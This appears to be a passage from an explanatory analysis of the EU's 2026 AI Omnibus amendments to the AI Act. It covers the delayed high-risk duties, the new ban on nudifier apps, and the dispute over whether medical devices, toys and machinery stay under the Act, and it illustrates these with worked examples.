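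Under recital 34, when a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system the Office supervises, the Office should reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. Article 85 sets no such deadline for answering a person who complains about the same system.

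## 18 and 26 March 2026: Parliament votes for a fixed delay and a ban on nudifier apps

On 18 March 2026, the day CDT Europe's article appeared, two committees of the European Parliament voted by 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to postpone the high-risk duties to fixed dates. The full Parliament agreed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Members also added a ban on nudifier apps, which make sexual or nude images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed this ban. The plenary largely confirmed the committees' text, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026), and negotiators planned their first political meeting for the same day.

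Campaigners had opposed a delay since July 2025, but they lost heavily on this point. The national governments had already chosen the same two dates on 13 March (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*). By the time the trilogue began, none of the three institutions was defending the August 2026 date.

### Who voted for the text, and why

The report that the European Parliament (2026) published on 19 March includes a roll call of the committee vote. By political group, the result was:

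| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Renew (liberal) | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| ECR (national conservative) | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| ESN (far right) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The Left | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The EPP, S&D and Renew had enough votes to pass the text on their own. EDRi had asked lawmakers in February to reject the whole AI Omnibus, but only The Left voted mostly against it. Even the Greens, often allies of the digital rights groups, voted eight to one in favour. The same text also banned nudifier apps and kept the public registration of self-exemptions, so some of the 101 members who voted for it may have done so despite disliking the delay.

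The two rapporteurs gave different reasons for being pleased. Arba Kokalari wanted "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. She said companies needed to know whether their systems were high-risk, and that Europe should not punish firms for adding AI features to safe products. Michael McNamara was glad to have found a compromise that at least the centrist parties could accept, and singled out the nudifier ban as something citizens expected. In their joint explanation, the rapporteurs said the postponement was necessary because the standards, guidelines and national authorities were late.

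The rapporteurs also declared about 25 sources of input, mostly companies and business associations, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral. EDRi, Access Now and Save the Children Europe are also on the list, so the campaigners reached the rapporteurs but did not persuade them on the delay.

### Where Parliament was stricter or laxer than the Commission

Apart from the ban, Parliament was stricter on several points. It kept a softened duty on companies to train their staff and the strict necessity test for providers of high-risk systems that use sensitive data. It gave generative AI systems already on the market until 2 November 2026 to start marking their output as AI-generated, three months earlier than the Commission had proposed. The final date was 2 December. Parliament also wanted to exclude developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk from the gentler fines for small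 mid-caps, but the final law does not include this exception.

Members of the European Parliament wanted less stringent AI Act obligations for AI in products such as toys and medical devices because other safety laws already cover those products, according to Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, an official summary of the adopted text.

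Parliament was also slightly laxer on the timetable, although its fixed dates sound firmer than the Commission's flexible ones.

### A fixed date instead of a floating one

The Commission had proposed that the duties for Annex III systems start six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems, they would start twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

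Parliament dropped the confirmation and kept only those two dates. The law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* (2026) notes that the Commission could therefore no longer bring the start forward if the standards were ready early.

This change delayed protections for people affected by AI by at most about ten months for Annex III systems and twelve months for Annex I systems. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, so even a decision on that day would have started the Annex III duties only in late January 2027 and the Annex I duties in late July 2027. A decision after 2 August 2027 would have changed nothing for either type of system. The actual delay is probably much shorter, because the standards were far from complete in the summer of 2026.

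In return, everyone got a date to plan for, including the authorities and the people the duties protect. If the start depended on standards, the people drafting them could influence when the law applies, and campaigners already accused industry of slowing down that work. Under the fixed dates, a company gains nothing from a late standard unless it can persuade lawmakers to amend the Act again. Campaigners might have valued this more than having a date to plan for.

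### How long the delay is

The European Parliament and Council kept Parliament's dates for the high-risk duties in the final law. Compared with the 2024 text, the main dates moved as follows:

| What starts | 2024 date | Date after the 2026 law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk duties for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
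| Compliance of older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | None |
| Marking of output by generative AI on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

The delay for Annex III systems is 16 months, though EDRi and eight other organisations put it at 15 in June. It is longer than the delay for AI in products, and it applies to the systems that worried rights groups most, such as those for hiring, credit, schools and policing. Product makers originally had a year longer than everyone else to prepare, and now have eight months longer.

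### Systems already on the market

For many products, the delay is longer than the table shows, because lawmakers moved the cut-off for older systems in Article 111(2) along with the starting dates. An Annex III system is now exempt from the duties if it reaches the market before 2 December 2027, unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

Two hypothetical companies sell software for scoring loan applicants. The programs work equally well, use similar data and have the same faults. One company makes its first sale to a bank on 1 December 2027, and the other makes its first sale a day later.

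The second company must manage risks, test its data for bias, write technical documentation and register the program. Banks that use it must tell applicants about it and assess its impact on fundamental rights. The first company and its customers have none of these duties under the AI Act, although the GDPR and equality law still apply to them. Two people with identical finances could have different rights because their banks chose different software.

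The first company also keeps its exemption for later sales. Recital 39 explains that the exemption covers a "type and model" of system, so it applies to every unit of that model if the first one went on the market before the cut-off. The company could sell the same program to hundreds more banks in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Without this explanation, one could have read Article 111(2) as exempting only the individual copies sold before the cut-off. Parliament's committee on culture and education wanted to delete the explanation, but it is in the final law.

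How long such an exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change of design. Recital 177 of the 2024 text equates this with a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to exempt systems, because many of them will never have had such an assessment. A lift controller may stay the same for twenty years, but many software exemptions could end within a few years, because a company that never significantly changed its software would soon lose customers to competitors. However, the rule also gives companies a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the system fairer, or to describe it as a minor update.

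### The later date for public authorities

Lawmakers left the 2 August 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities unchanged, so the AI Omnibus changes nothing for an authority that has used a system since 2025. It makes a large difference for systems that reach the market between August 2026 and December 2027. A company launching software in September 2026 to decide who qualifies for housing benefit would originally have had to comply from the first day, but now has almost four years. Unlike some bank customers, the people who depend on such decisions often cannot go elsewhere, which makes the long wait harder to defend. Still, 2030 is a firm end date, and private employers and banks have nothing similar.

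### Does the delay reward a rush to market?

EDRi and its co-signatories argue that the delay gives providers a "counter-productive incentive" to launch systems before the new deadline. The incentive is probably real, since Slaughter and May, a law firm whose clients include the companies concerned, also wondered whether there would be a rush.

The 2024 text already had this exemption, with a cut-off of August 2026, and companies could have rushed to sell before then. With the AI Omnibus, lawmakers gave them 16 more months to do so, at a time when AI products are multiplying quickly.

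The strength of the incentive is uncertain, and nobody can measure its effect yet because the deadline is still a year away. Few firms would launch an unfinished product just to save the roughly €10,000 that the Commission expected compliance to cost. Some may value the freedom from scrutiny more than the money. Others will have large customers, such as banks, that ask for proof of compliance even when the law does not require it.

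Lawmakers could have kept the delay and still removed most of the incentive by leaving the cut-off for the exemption at August 2026 and requiring every system launched after that date to comply from December 2027. Companies would have had the same time to prepare, and the new dates would not have permanently exempted any more systems.

### Was more time the right answer to missing standards?

The European Parliament and Council concluded that the missing standards and unready national authorities put the application of the duties at risk and could raise costs significantly. A company that designed its own procedures in 2026 might have had to redo them once the standards came out.

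EDRi and its co-signatories replied that the Commission should have fixed the causes by publishing guidance on time, paying for properly staffed authorities and providing usable tools. They added that companies would have to prepare sooner or later. This criticism of the Commission is convincing, since the Commission had known about the problems for a long time. It was less useful to members voting in March, because the guidelines were also late and no budget decision could have produced trained inspectors by August.

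The two gaps also do not justify the same delay for every system. The late approval of assessment bodies is a strong reason for more time, but it mainly affects Annex I systems, for which the obligations were not due to apply until 2027. Most providers of Annex III systems do their own assessments, and if their national authority isn't ready, they are supervised less but have no extra work to do.

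The missing standards affected Annex III providers more directly, because nobody had agreed how to measure things such as whether a system's accuracy is "appropriate". Other duties need no technical standard. For example, an employer can already tell applicants that it uses AI and put a competent person in charge of the system, and a public body can describe whom its software will affect and how those people can complain. Lawmakers nevertheless postponed nearly all the rules on classification and all the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers together. Starting the simpler duties in 2026 would have been more complicated, since deployers rely partly on instructions that providers have yet to write, but it would have given people some protection during the 16-month delay.

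Parliament exempted only Article 6(5) from the delay, and the final law kept this exemption. Article 6(5) requires the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and the Commission had little basis for arguing that it needed standards to write them.

### The standards in late 2026

The quality management standard, EN 18286, took effect in October 2026, which gives providers of Annex III systems more than 13 months to work with it before their duties begin. But the standard covers how a company organises its work, such as its procedures for testing and correcting faults. A provider can follow it and still not know how accurate a credit-scoring system must be, or how much bias in its data is acceptable.

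The 2026 law calls on the Commission to have standards and other support ready "in due time", but only in a non-binding recital. The Commission has binding deadlines for some other tasks. It must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety law by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. EDRi and its co-signatories wanted this kind of help, but the monitoring guidance could arrive only three months before Annex III providers need it.

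If the remaining standards are late again, the duties will start anyway. The Commission could fill the gaps with common specifications under Article 41, as it could have done before. If it does not, companies may ask for a second postponement in 2027 and could cite the first as a precedent.

### Why Parliament wanted to ban nudifier apps

In early 2026, people used Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, to mass-produce fake nude images from photographs of real people. In late January, the Commission announced an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. At a hearing on 26 January, members of Parliament pressed the Commission to use its full powers and pushed for a ban on such apps, according to Andrews's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. Just before the plenary voted in March, a Dutch court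 ruled that the app must be disabled in the Netherlands, according to DutchNews' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026).

Article 5 of the AI Act already banned several harmful practices, but the culture committee saw "significant legal uncertainty" about whether any of those bans covered nudifier apps.

The Greens claimed credit for proposing the ban during Parliament's negotiations. In Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* (2026), their negotiator Kim van Sparrentak called it a "huge win for women's rights and child protection". National governments had independently included a ban in their own position, which also covered child sexual abuse material. Such a ban was easy to support because the harm was recent and simple to understand, the victims were mostly women and children, and hardly any respectable company would defend a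 product made for this purpose.

It probably also helped hold the majority together, since van Sparrentak and most of her group voted for the committees' text. But the Greens had other reasons to support the text, such as the restored register.

### What the ban covers

The final law contains two bans. One covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, and breaches carry the AI Act's highest fines.

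Legislators had to decide what to do about general image generators, which almost anyone can misuse. Parliament's version exempted systems with "effective safety measures". The final text is more detailed, and its effect on providers depends on the kind of product:

- An app intended for undressing people in photographs without their consent is illegal to sell.
- A general image generator is illegal to sell if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and its provider has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this.
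- A generator with good safeguards remains legal even if someone gets around them, but the provider must take reasonable steps to correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

According to recital 12, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. They can include removing certain images from the training data, training a model to refuse requests, and filtering its output.

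Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Because the AI Act defines a deployer as someone who uses AI professionally, the ban probably doesn't apply to a teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo. Criminal law may still apply, and the 2026 law doesn't change it.

Terms such as "reasonable and adequate" are as open to interpretation as the wording of the high-risk requirements, and no harmonised standard explains them. Yet lawmakers set the ban to start little more than four months after the law's entry into force. They evidently thought that companies could apply broad rules without standards when the harm was serious enough. The comparison is limited because blocking one kind of image is a much narrower task than documenting and testing a whole system, but it weakens the argument that the high-risk duties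 were unworkable until the standards arrived.

### Objections to the wording

EDRi and its co-signatories agreed that the abuse was real and severe, but feared that a broadly worded ban would affect people it was not meant for, including sex workers, researchers, security testers and people looking for information about sexual health. They also thought it wrong to hold a provider liable merely because someone could manipulate or "jailbreak" a general-purpose system.

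The final text addresses much of this criticism. It requires more than a technical possibility of misuse, and recital 12 excludes medical images, pictures of people who cannot be identified, and artistic nudes that do not realistically depict an identifiable person. The complaint that lawmakers focused on body parts and identifiability instead of consent is also hard to accept, because lack of consent is a condition of the ban on intimate material, and nobody can tell whose consent is missing if the person cannot be identified.

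The risk of excessive filtering is more serious. A provider of a general image generator usually can't tell whether the person in an uploaded photo has agreed. The cheapest way to avoid a fine is to block all nudity, including lawful images that adults make of themselves. The 2026 law doesn't require this, but it gives companies much more reason to block too much than too little.

Security testing also remains a problem. Recital 13 allows authorised testing of whether systems produce child sexual abuse material, where national law permits it, but there is no matching passage for intimate images of adults. An outside researcher who tries to undress a stranger in a photo to test the filters could be deliberately making prohibited material. Using pictures of consenting volunteers would avoid this, but it makes testing slower.

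### Objections to using an omnibus

The same organisations objected to the procedure. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. EDRi and its co-signatories wanted lawmakers to use this review, with time to consult the people affected. They argued that adding the ban to a proposal meant for technical simplifications set a bad precedent.

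The culture committee drew the opposite conclusion from the same article. It thought Parliament should act itself because the Commission had missed the deadline for its previous assessment. Even after an assessment under Article 112, the Commission would still have had to propose an amendment to the list of bans, and Parliament and the Council would have had to negotiate it. Since only the Commission can formally propose EU legislation, the AI Omnibus was the quickest way for Parliament to get a ban.

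The Commission's original proposal contained no ban, however, so its consultations could not cover the wording. Groups representing sex workers or victims had only a few weeks to react before the committees voted. It would have been inconsistent for campaigners who had criticised the Commission for skipping an impact assessment to approve of the same haste just because they sympathised with the aim.

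### How the ban changed the way people saw the package

EDRi and its co-signatories also warned against using "a headline ban" to make a deregulatory package look as if it protected rights. There is some evidence for this effect. DutchNews mentioned only the ban in its headline and didn't mention the delay until the second paragraph. Slaughter and May called the ban perhaps the most notable change. Parliament's press release was more balanced and put the delay first in its title.

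The ban on nudifier apps could draw more attention than the delay without anyone hiding the delay, because a ban is easier to report than a new starting date for technical documentation. But the ban does nothing for people whom faulty software rejects for a job or a loan. They have to wait until December 2027 for the AI Act's high-risk safeguards.

The organisations also asked why this harm had received urgent attention when others had not. Police and migration authorities may still use AI that supposedly recognises emotions, and European companies may export systems they cannot legally sell in the EU. EDRi and its co-signatories wanted lawmakers to address these gaps urgently, but through a proper review of the banned practices, which by their own account of the procedure would take longer than the nudifier ban did.

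## March to May 2026: whether medical devices, toys and machinery stay under the AI Act

On 26 March, Parliament also backed moving all 12 product groups in Section A of Annex I, including medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery, to Section B, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission had not proposed this. According to BSI (2026), a British testing and certification company, the idea came from a parallel revision of the EU's medical device law. Doctors, hospitals, consumer groups and product testers opposed the move, while 48 industry associations had asked for it. The trilogue broke down over the dispute at the end of April.

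### How Sections A and B work

Section A of the 2024 text lists 12 product laws and Section B lists eight. A company whose product falls under a Section A law must follow both that law and the AI Act, but it does not need two separate approvals. Under Article 43(3), the maker of a medical device goes through the assessment in the medical device law, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. A notified body, an officially approved testing organisation, does the checking. The maker may also run a single quality management system for both laws.

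Section B covers products such as cars, trains and aircraft. An AI safety component in one of these still counts as high-risk, but its provider and deployer have almost no duties under the AI Act. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the product's own law. The European Parliament and Council expect those laws to include matching requirements "in due course", but have not given a date. Even then, the product laws will adopt only the requirements for the system, such as suitable data and human oversight. The AI Act's duties for deployers, its complaint procedure and fundamental rights bodies' access to documents do not apply to these products.

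### What Parliament wanted to change

The European Parliament voted to delete Section A and, in the same text, to amend 12 product laws in nearly identical words. Under each law:

- the AI Act's "relevant requirements" for high-risk systems would count as essential safety requirements for the product;
- the Commission could update the essential requirements through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts itself and that Parliament or the Council can block;
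- the Commission could not demand more of high-risk AI than the AI Act does.

Parliament argued that applying two laws side by side could create legal uncertainty and extra costs without protecting anyone better.

Because of the first point, AI in medical devices would have kept some AI-specific rules even if the Commission never adopted a delegated act. But the word "relevant" left it unclear which requirements applied to which product. Five of the 12 laws are directives, so member states would normally have had to change their national laws. The amendments also carried over only the requirements for the AI system itself, so hospitals and other deployers would have had no AI Act duties for AI in these products.

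### Objections from doctors, standards experts and consumer groups

The European doctors' committee CPME and HOPE, a federation of hospital and healthcare associations, objected before Parliament's committees voted. In their *Open letter to safeguard safe, transparent, and accountable AI for Medical Devices* (2026) of 10 March, they argued that medical device law was not designed for systems that learn from data. It does not explicitly deal with biased or unrepresentative training data, or with models that perform worse over time. Without the AI Act, they said, each notified body would decide for itself what to check. They also expected certification to make doctors and hospitals more willing to use AI.

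CPME and HOPE had official support for their main point. In June 2025 the EU bodies that coordinate the rules on AI and on medical devices had endorsed joint guidance describing the AI Act as complementing device law. CPME and HOPE were probably too optimistic about how easily the two laws fit together. They noted that the same notified bodies would handle both, but BSI, itself a notified body, pointed out that staff approved to assess medical devices are not necessarily competent to assess AI.

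A day later, AI safety organisations and experts, including some who had helped write the Act's technical standards, also warned against softer rules for products, according to MLex's *Safety bodies, experts warn against softening EU AI Act's overlap* (2026). After the April talks, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the AI standards work at CEN and CENELEC, said he hoped lawmakers would not change the structure of the high-risk rules, because this would invalidate some of the foundations of several years' work (quoted in Casovan, *Notes from the AI Governance Center*). It would have been odd to make the drafters redo parts of standards that were already late.

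On 24 March, three legal researchers examined hospitals more closely in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*. Many risks appear only when clinicians use a device, but medical device law mainly regulates manufacturers. They warned that without the AI Act, hospitals would have no comparable duty to monitor an AI system or ensure staff know when to question it. This was the most accurate of the warnings, because Parliament's text included substitutes for the Act's requirements for manufacturers but not for its duties on hospitals.

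Health Action International also warned that the safeguards for manufacturers would depend on future delegated acts. That was only partly true of the text the plenary adopted two days later, which made the AI Act's requirements part of device law without waiting for a delegated act. Keeping medical devices in Section A would not have protected patients immediately, because the duties would not start until August 2028 in any case.

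CPME's general assembly adopted its own amendments, announced on 25 March. In CPME's *‘Move fast and break things’ must not endanger patient safety* (2026), its rapporteur on AI, Christian Lovis, explained that generative AI may give different answers to the same prompt, so it needs safeguards such as human oversight.

The largest coalition formed on 8 April, ahead of the trilogue, when 32 organisations and two individual experts signed HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They included BEUC, EDRi, Equinet and the Ada Lovelace Institute, as well as the doctors' and hospitals' groups. One of the experts, Laura Caroli, had worked on the negotiations for the original Act. The signatories asked lawmakers to keep Section A and warned that moving AI rules into about 12 other laws would create loopholes and different requirements for each industry.

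TÜV Verband, TÜV AI.Lab and the TIC Council also signed. They represent or belong to companies that test and certify products for a fee, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The letter lists conformity assessment bodies among its signatories but doesn't mention this interest. It is hard to tell how much money was at stake, because product laws in Section B can also require outside assessments. BSI, which separately asked lawmakers to keep Section A, expected the move to reduce the role of notified bodies and was already investing in AI expertise. The testers know better than most what an assessment can find, but the doctors' support for assessments is more convincing because they don't earn the fees.

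Toys were the signatories' other main example. The EU's new toy safety law refers to the AI Act for classifying AI safety components, and the signatories feared a gap in children's protection. Products in Section B keep their high-risk classification, so the signatories were wrong that toys would lose it, but the duties that go with it would no longer have applied directly. The number of toys affected is probably small. A ride-on car that uses a camera to brake before hitting a wall could be high-risk if it needs an outside assessment. A doll that chats with a child may not be high-risk unless a fault in its AI could endanger the child.

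### An example: software that looks for skin cancer

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that examines photographs of moles. The company tested it on 1,000 photographs of confirmed skin cancers, and it found 923 (92%). Only 50 of the photographs showed dark skin. The program found 30 of those cancers (60%), compared with 893 of the other 950 (94%).

| | Medical device law alone | Device law and AI Act (Section A) | Parliament's amendment |
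|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for bias | Company must prove safety and performance, but has no explicit duty to look for bias | Company must also examine its data for bias and gaps | Same as Section A, as part of device law |
| Transparency | Instructions for use, with performance and risks | Also accuracy for particular groups where appropriate, and how to interpret the output | Same as Section A, as part of device law |
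| Hospital's duties | No comparable duties | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff, keep logs, stop and report if there is a risk | None under the AI Act |

Under device law alone, whether a notified body asks for separate results by skin colour or accepts the 92% might depend on how careful it is. If the AI Act applies as well, the company has to check whether results differ by skin colour, and the hospital should learn of any difference from the instructions.

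For the manufacturer, Parliament's amendment would have been much closer to the second column than the first. If the hospital's dermatologists suspected that the program was missing cancers in patients with dark skin, the AI Act would not have required the hospital to stop using it and report the problem, although national health law and professional duties could still have done so. Read literally, Parliament's text would even have ended the hospital's duty to support AI literacy for this program, but not for a chatbot that books appointments.

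Even under Section A, patients lack some of the Act's protections. The duty to tell people about the use of AI and the fundamental rights impact assessment apply only to Annex III systems, so they would not help a patient whose suspicious mole is checked by an AI medical device.

Data rules also achieve little if assessors cannot examine the data. BSI noticed that the Commission's November proposal would have stopped notified bodies from reviewing or testing the data behind Section A products. The European Parliament and Council restored the references that allow these checks in the final law. This probably matters more to patients than much of what the two sides argued about in public.

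### Industry's case

Industry made its case in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), dated 12 March. CECIMO, the machine tool association, published the same text a week later as *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). The 48 signatories included the medical technology associations MedTech Europe and COCIR, which put medical device makers on the opposite side from the doctors who use their products. Makers of cars and trains also signed, although their products were already in Section B.

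The associations argued that companies already subject to strict product safety laws now faced a "double or even triple layer of regulation". A machine builder that adds an AI safety function, or a company that makes connected radio equipment, would have to show that it complies with both its product law and the AI Act. Overlapping and possibly conflicting assessments and paperwork could delay certification and keep new products off the market. They wanted the authorities that already knew each product to handle its AI as well.

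They also argued that a small company with a high-risk system could face €319,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year after that, figures they attributed to the Commission. A higher estimate, from the interview study by Kilian and colleagues, was €600,000 including certification and staff, which would reduce a small company's profit by 30 to 40%.

These figures are far higher than the Commission's maximum of roughly €10,000 plus verification. The larger sums probably include building a quality management system from nothing, which medical device makers must already have by law. More importantly, they cover the whole cost of complying with the AI Act rather than just the cost of its overlap with product laws. If the same requirements moved into the product laws, companies would save only the cost of duplicated work. They could save most of the €319,000 only if the requirements became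 much weaker, which is what the critics feared.

In April, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP of up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs. Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* quotes the figure without a calculation. The Commission originally estimated compliance costs for all high-risk systems at no more than about €600 million a year, so €31 billion would equal more than 50 years of those costs. The Commission's estimate may well be too low, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

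The associations also asked for a separate law containing only the delay, like the one the EU passed for its sustainability rules in 2025. Parliament approved that law less than two months after the Commission proposed it. With a separate law, the dispute over products could not have put the delay at risk.

### Which solution is simpler?

Both sides claimed to be defending simplicity. On 5 May, BEUC and three other groups wrote in BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that there was no duplication to remove because the product laws contain nothing equivalent to the AI Act. They weakened this claim by conceding that some of those laws address AI risks to a very limited extent. The industry associations did not name any two requirements that a company could not meet at the same time.

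Whether Section A or Section B is easier for a company depends on what it sells. A manufacturer that makes only lifts would probably find Section B easier, because it would deal with one main law and the authorities it already knows. A company that sells the same AI module for lifts, medical beds and toys would be better off under Section A, where the same AI requirements apply directly to all three. Section B would also create more work for authorities and standards drafters, who would have to keep a dozen sets of rules consistent.

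The campaigners overstated the legislative effort, because Parliament had already drafted the 12 amendments. But industry would still have had to deal with the AI Act, because Parliament's text made the product laws refer to the Act's requirements instead of copying them. A lift manufacturer, for example, would have had to read both the AI Act and the law on lifts.

Industry's complaint about double certification has a similar weakness, because Article 43(3) already combines the assessments. The practical problem is that manufacturers may have to wait if too few notified bodies have the approvals they need under both the AI Act and the product law. Lawmakers could fix that without moving any products, and the final law lets existing notified bodies assess AI under certain conditions while they seek the additional approval, for which they must apply by January 2028.

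VDMA, the German machine builders' association, suggested avoiding duplication another way, by not applying the AI Act to any risk that a more specific product law covered. The rule would be short and need no further legislation, but each company would have to judge for itself whether its product law covered a problem such as biased data, and authorities might later disagree.

### Germany and the failed talks of 28 April

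Germany has a large machinery industry, and its government took industry's side. At the Hannover Messe trade fair on 19 April, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that industrial AI needed more regulatory freedom than consumer AI, and that he would try to exempt it from the current rules where possible (Reuters, 2026). Lawmakers from his coalition partner, the Social Democrats, wrote to German members of the European Parliament before the negotiations, urging them to oppose the changes, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*.

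The trilogue on 28 April lasted 12 hours and ended without an agreement. Foo (2026), in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*, reports that the obstacle was that some countries and some members of Parliament wanted to exempt industries with their own safety laws. According to Casovan, the Council as a whole and the Commission opposed the exemption. Germany was therefore siding with Parliament against the national governments' common position. The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) describes a similar division, with Parliament's centre-right and Germany on one side, and several member states and the centre-left on the other.

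Parliament's negotiators were also divided. Arba Kokalari of the EPP said Parliament had a strong mandate for simplification and the Council needed to show it was serious. Her fellow rapporteur Michael McNamara saw the logic of reducing overlaps, but warned that the move could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat, feared "twelve separate compliance logics" and wanted to seek alternatives. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens called the breakdown a "German EPP coup together with the far right", yet she and most of the Social Democrats and Greens on the committees had voted in March for the package that contained the move.

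Germany could not have blocked an agreement in the Council alone, because blocking one takes at least four states. But the high-risk duties would start on 2 August if the talks failed, so anyone who could hold up an agreement gained influence as that date approached. The deadline mainly put pressure on those who wanted to delay the duties. A breakdown would have kept the original starting date, in line with EDRi's call for lawmakers to reject the whole AI Omnibus.

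### Only machinery moves to Section B

In their overall agreement on 7 May, the negotiators moved only machinery out of Section A, leaving the other 11 product groups, including medical devices and toys, where they were. EDRi and its co-signatories later wrote that pressure from Berlin had helped shift the debate towards industry's preferred outcome. The result fits that explanation, since VDMA had named the transfer of machinery as its minimum demand. But moving only machinery was also an obvious compromise between moving all 12 groups and moving none.

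AI in machinery will still be subject to AI rules, under the EU's Machinery Regulation. New requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties start for other products. The European Parliament and Council instructed the Commission to write these requirements in delegated acts and to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The new requirements must reflect the Act's requirements for the AI system itself and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. This list of duties for manufacturers is longer than the one Parliament proposed in March.

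The German industry federation BDI welcomed the result, saying that AI covered by the Machinery Regulation would no longer automatically count as high-risk. That is not quite right, because the high-risk classification remains and determines which systems the delegated acts will cover. VDMA had less reason to welcome the result, since it had opposed adding new AI requirements to the product rules and warned that a halfway solution might be worse than the original law.

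EDRi and its co-signatories objected that machinery law was not made for problems such as bias, opaque decisions and the monitoring of workers. The delegated acts could cover bias and opaque decisions, but the Commission has to add rules on them as "health and safety requirements", a category that does not naturally include unfair treatment. If the Commission is late, neither the AI Act's duties nor any replacement for them will apply to machinery, although the general safety requirements for machines will remain.

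For the 11 product groups still in Section A, the Commission must identify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because a product law already protects people at least as well. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* quotes a warning from BEUC director general Agustín Reyna that delegated acts limiting these duties "could undermine current safeguards". The risk is real but limited, because the Commission may not reduce the overall level of protection or limit deployers' duties, and Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. The hospital in the skin cancer example will therefore keep its duties whatever the Commission decides about the manufacturer.

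DIGITALEUROPE called the treatment of medical devices a "missed opportunity" because 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized and would still face both laws. The outcome was a clear success for the doctors and hospitals.

### The narrower definition of a safety component

The definition of a safety component helps to decide how many AI systems count as high-risk under Annex I. The 2024 text covered components that fulfil a "safety function" and components whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not explain what a safety function was. Lawmakers now define it as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. They also added three rules to Article 6:

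- AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.
- It is one after all if its failure would endanger health and safety.
- A product does not meet the condition of needing an outside assessment if it needs one only for other reasons, such as radio interference.

The second rule cancels much of the first, so the Commission's example of AI that controls a lift's doors would be treated as before. The third may make more difference for makers of connected devices. VDMA had wanted to go further by excluding any component that a product needs to function. That wording might have exempted AI that steers a machine, because the machine could not run without it.

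EDRi and its co-signatories acknowledged that the second rule was important, but worried that providers would describe risky systems as efficiency tools. The legal test depends on what happens when a system fails, so calling it an efficiency tool does not exempt it. But the provider applies the test first, and if it decides that a system is not a safety component, it does not have to enter that decision in the public register, although it must do so when it exempts a system under Annex III.

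### An example: a robot arm in a bottling plant

Suppose a bottling plant buys a robot arm in the autumn of 2028 to stack crates near its workers. The arm needs an outside assessment before sale and contains three AI systems:

| AI system | If it fails | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops the arm when a person comes close | The arm may hit someone | Yes, because its purpose is to prevent injuries |
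| Software that adjusts the arm's speed to stack more crates | The arm may move too fast near people | Yes, although the maker sells it as a way to raise output |
| Camera that spots crooked labels | Some bottles look untidy | No |

Under the 2024 text, the arm's maker would have had to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation for the first two systems. Now it follows the Machinery Regulation, including the new AI requirements if the Commission has finished them. EUROGIP, a French organisation that monitors European rules on occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The maker has no high-risk duties for the label camera under either version.

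The change is larger for the bottling company. Under the 2024 text, it would have had the same deployer duties as the hospital in the skin cancer example, and would also have had to tell its workers about the high-risk AI before using it. None of these duties now applies to the arm. The company must still protect its staff under workplace safety law, but that law was not written to address AI logs or oversight.

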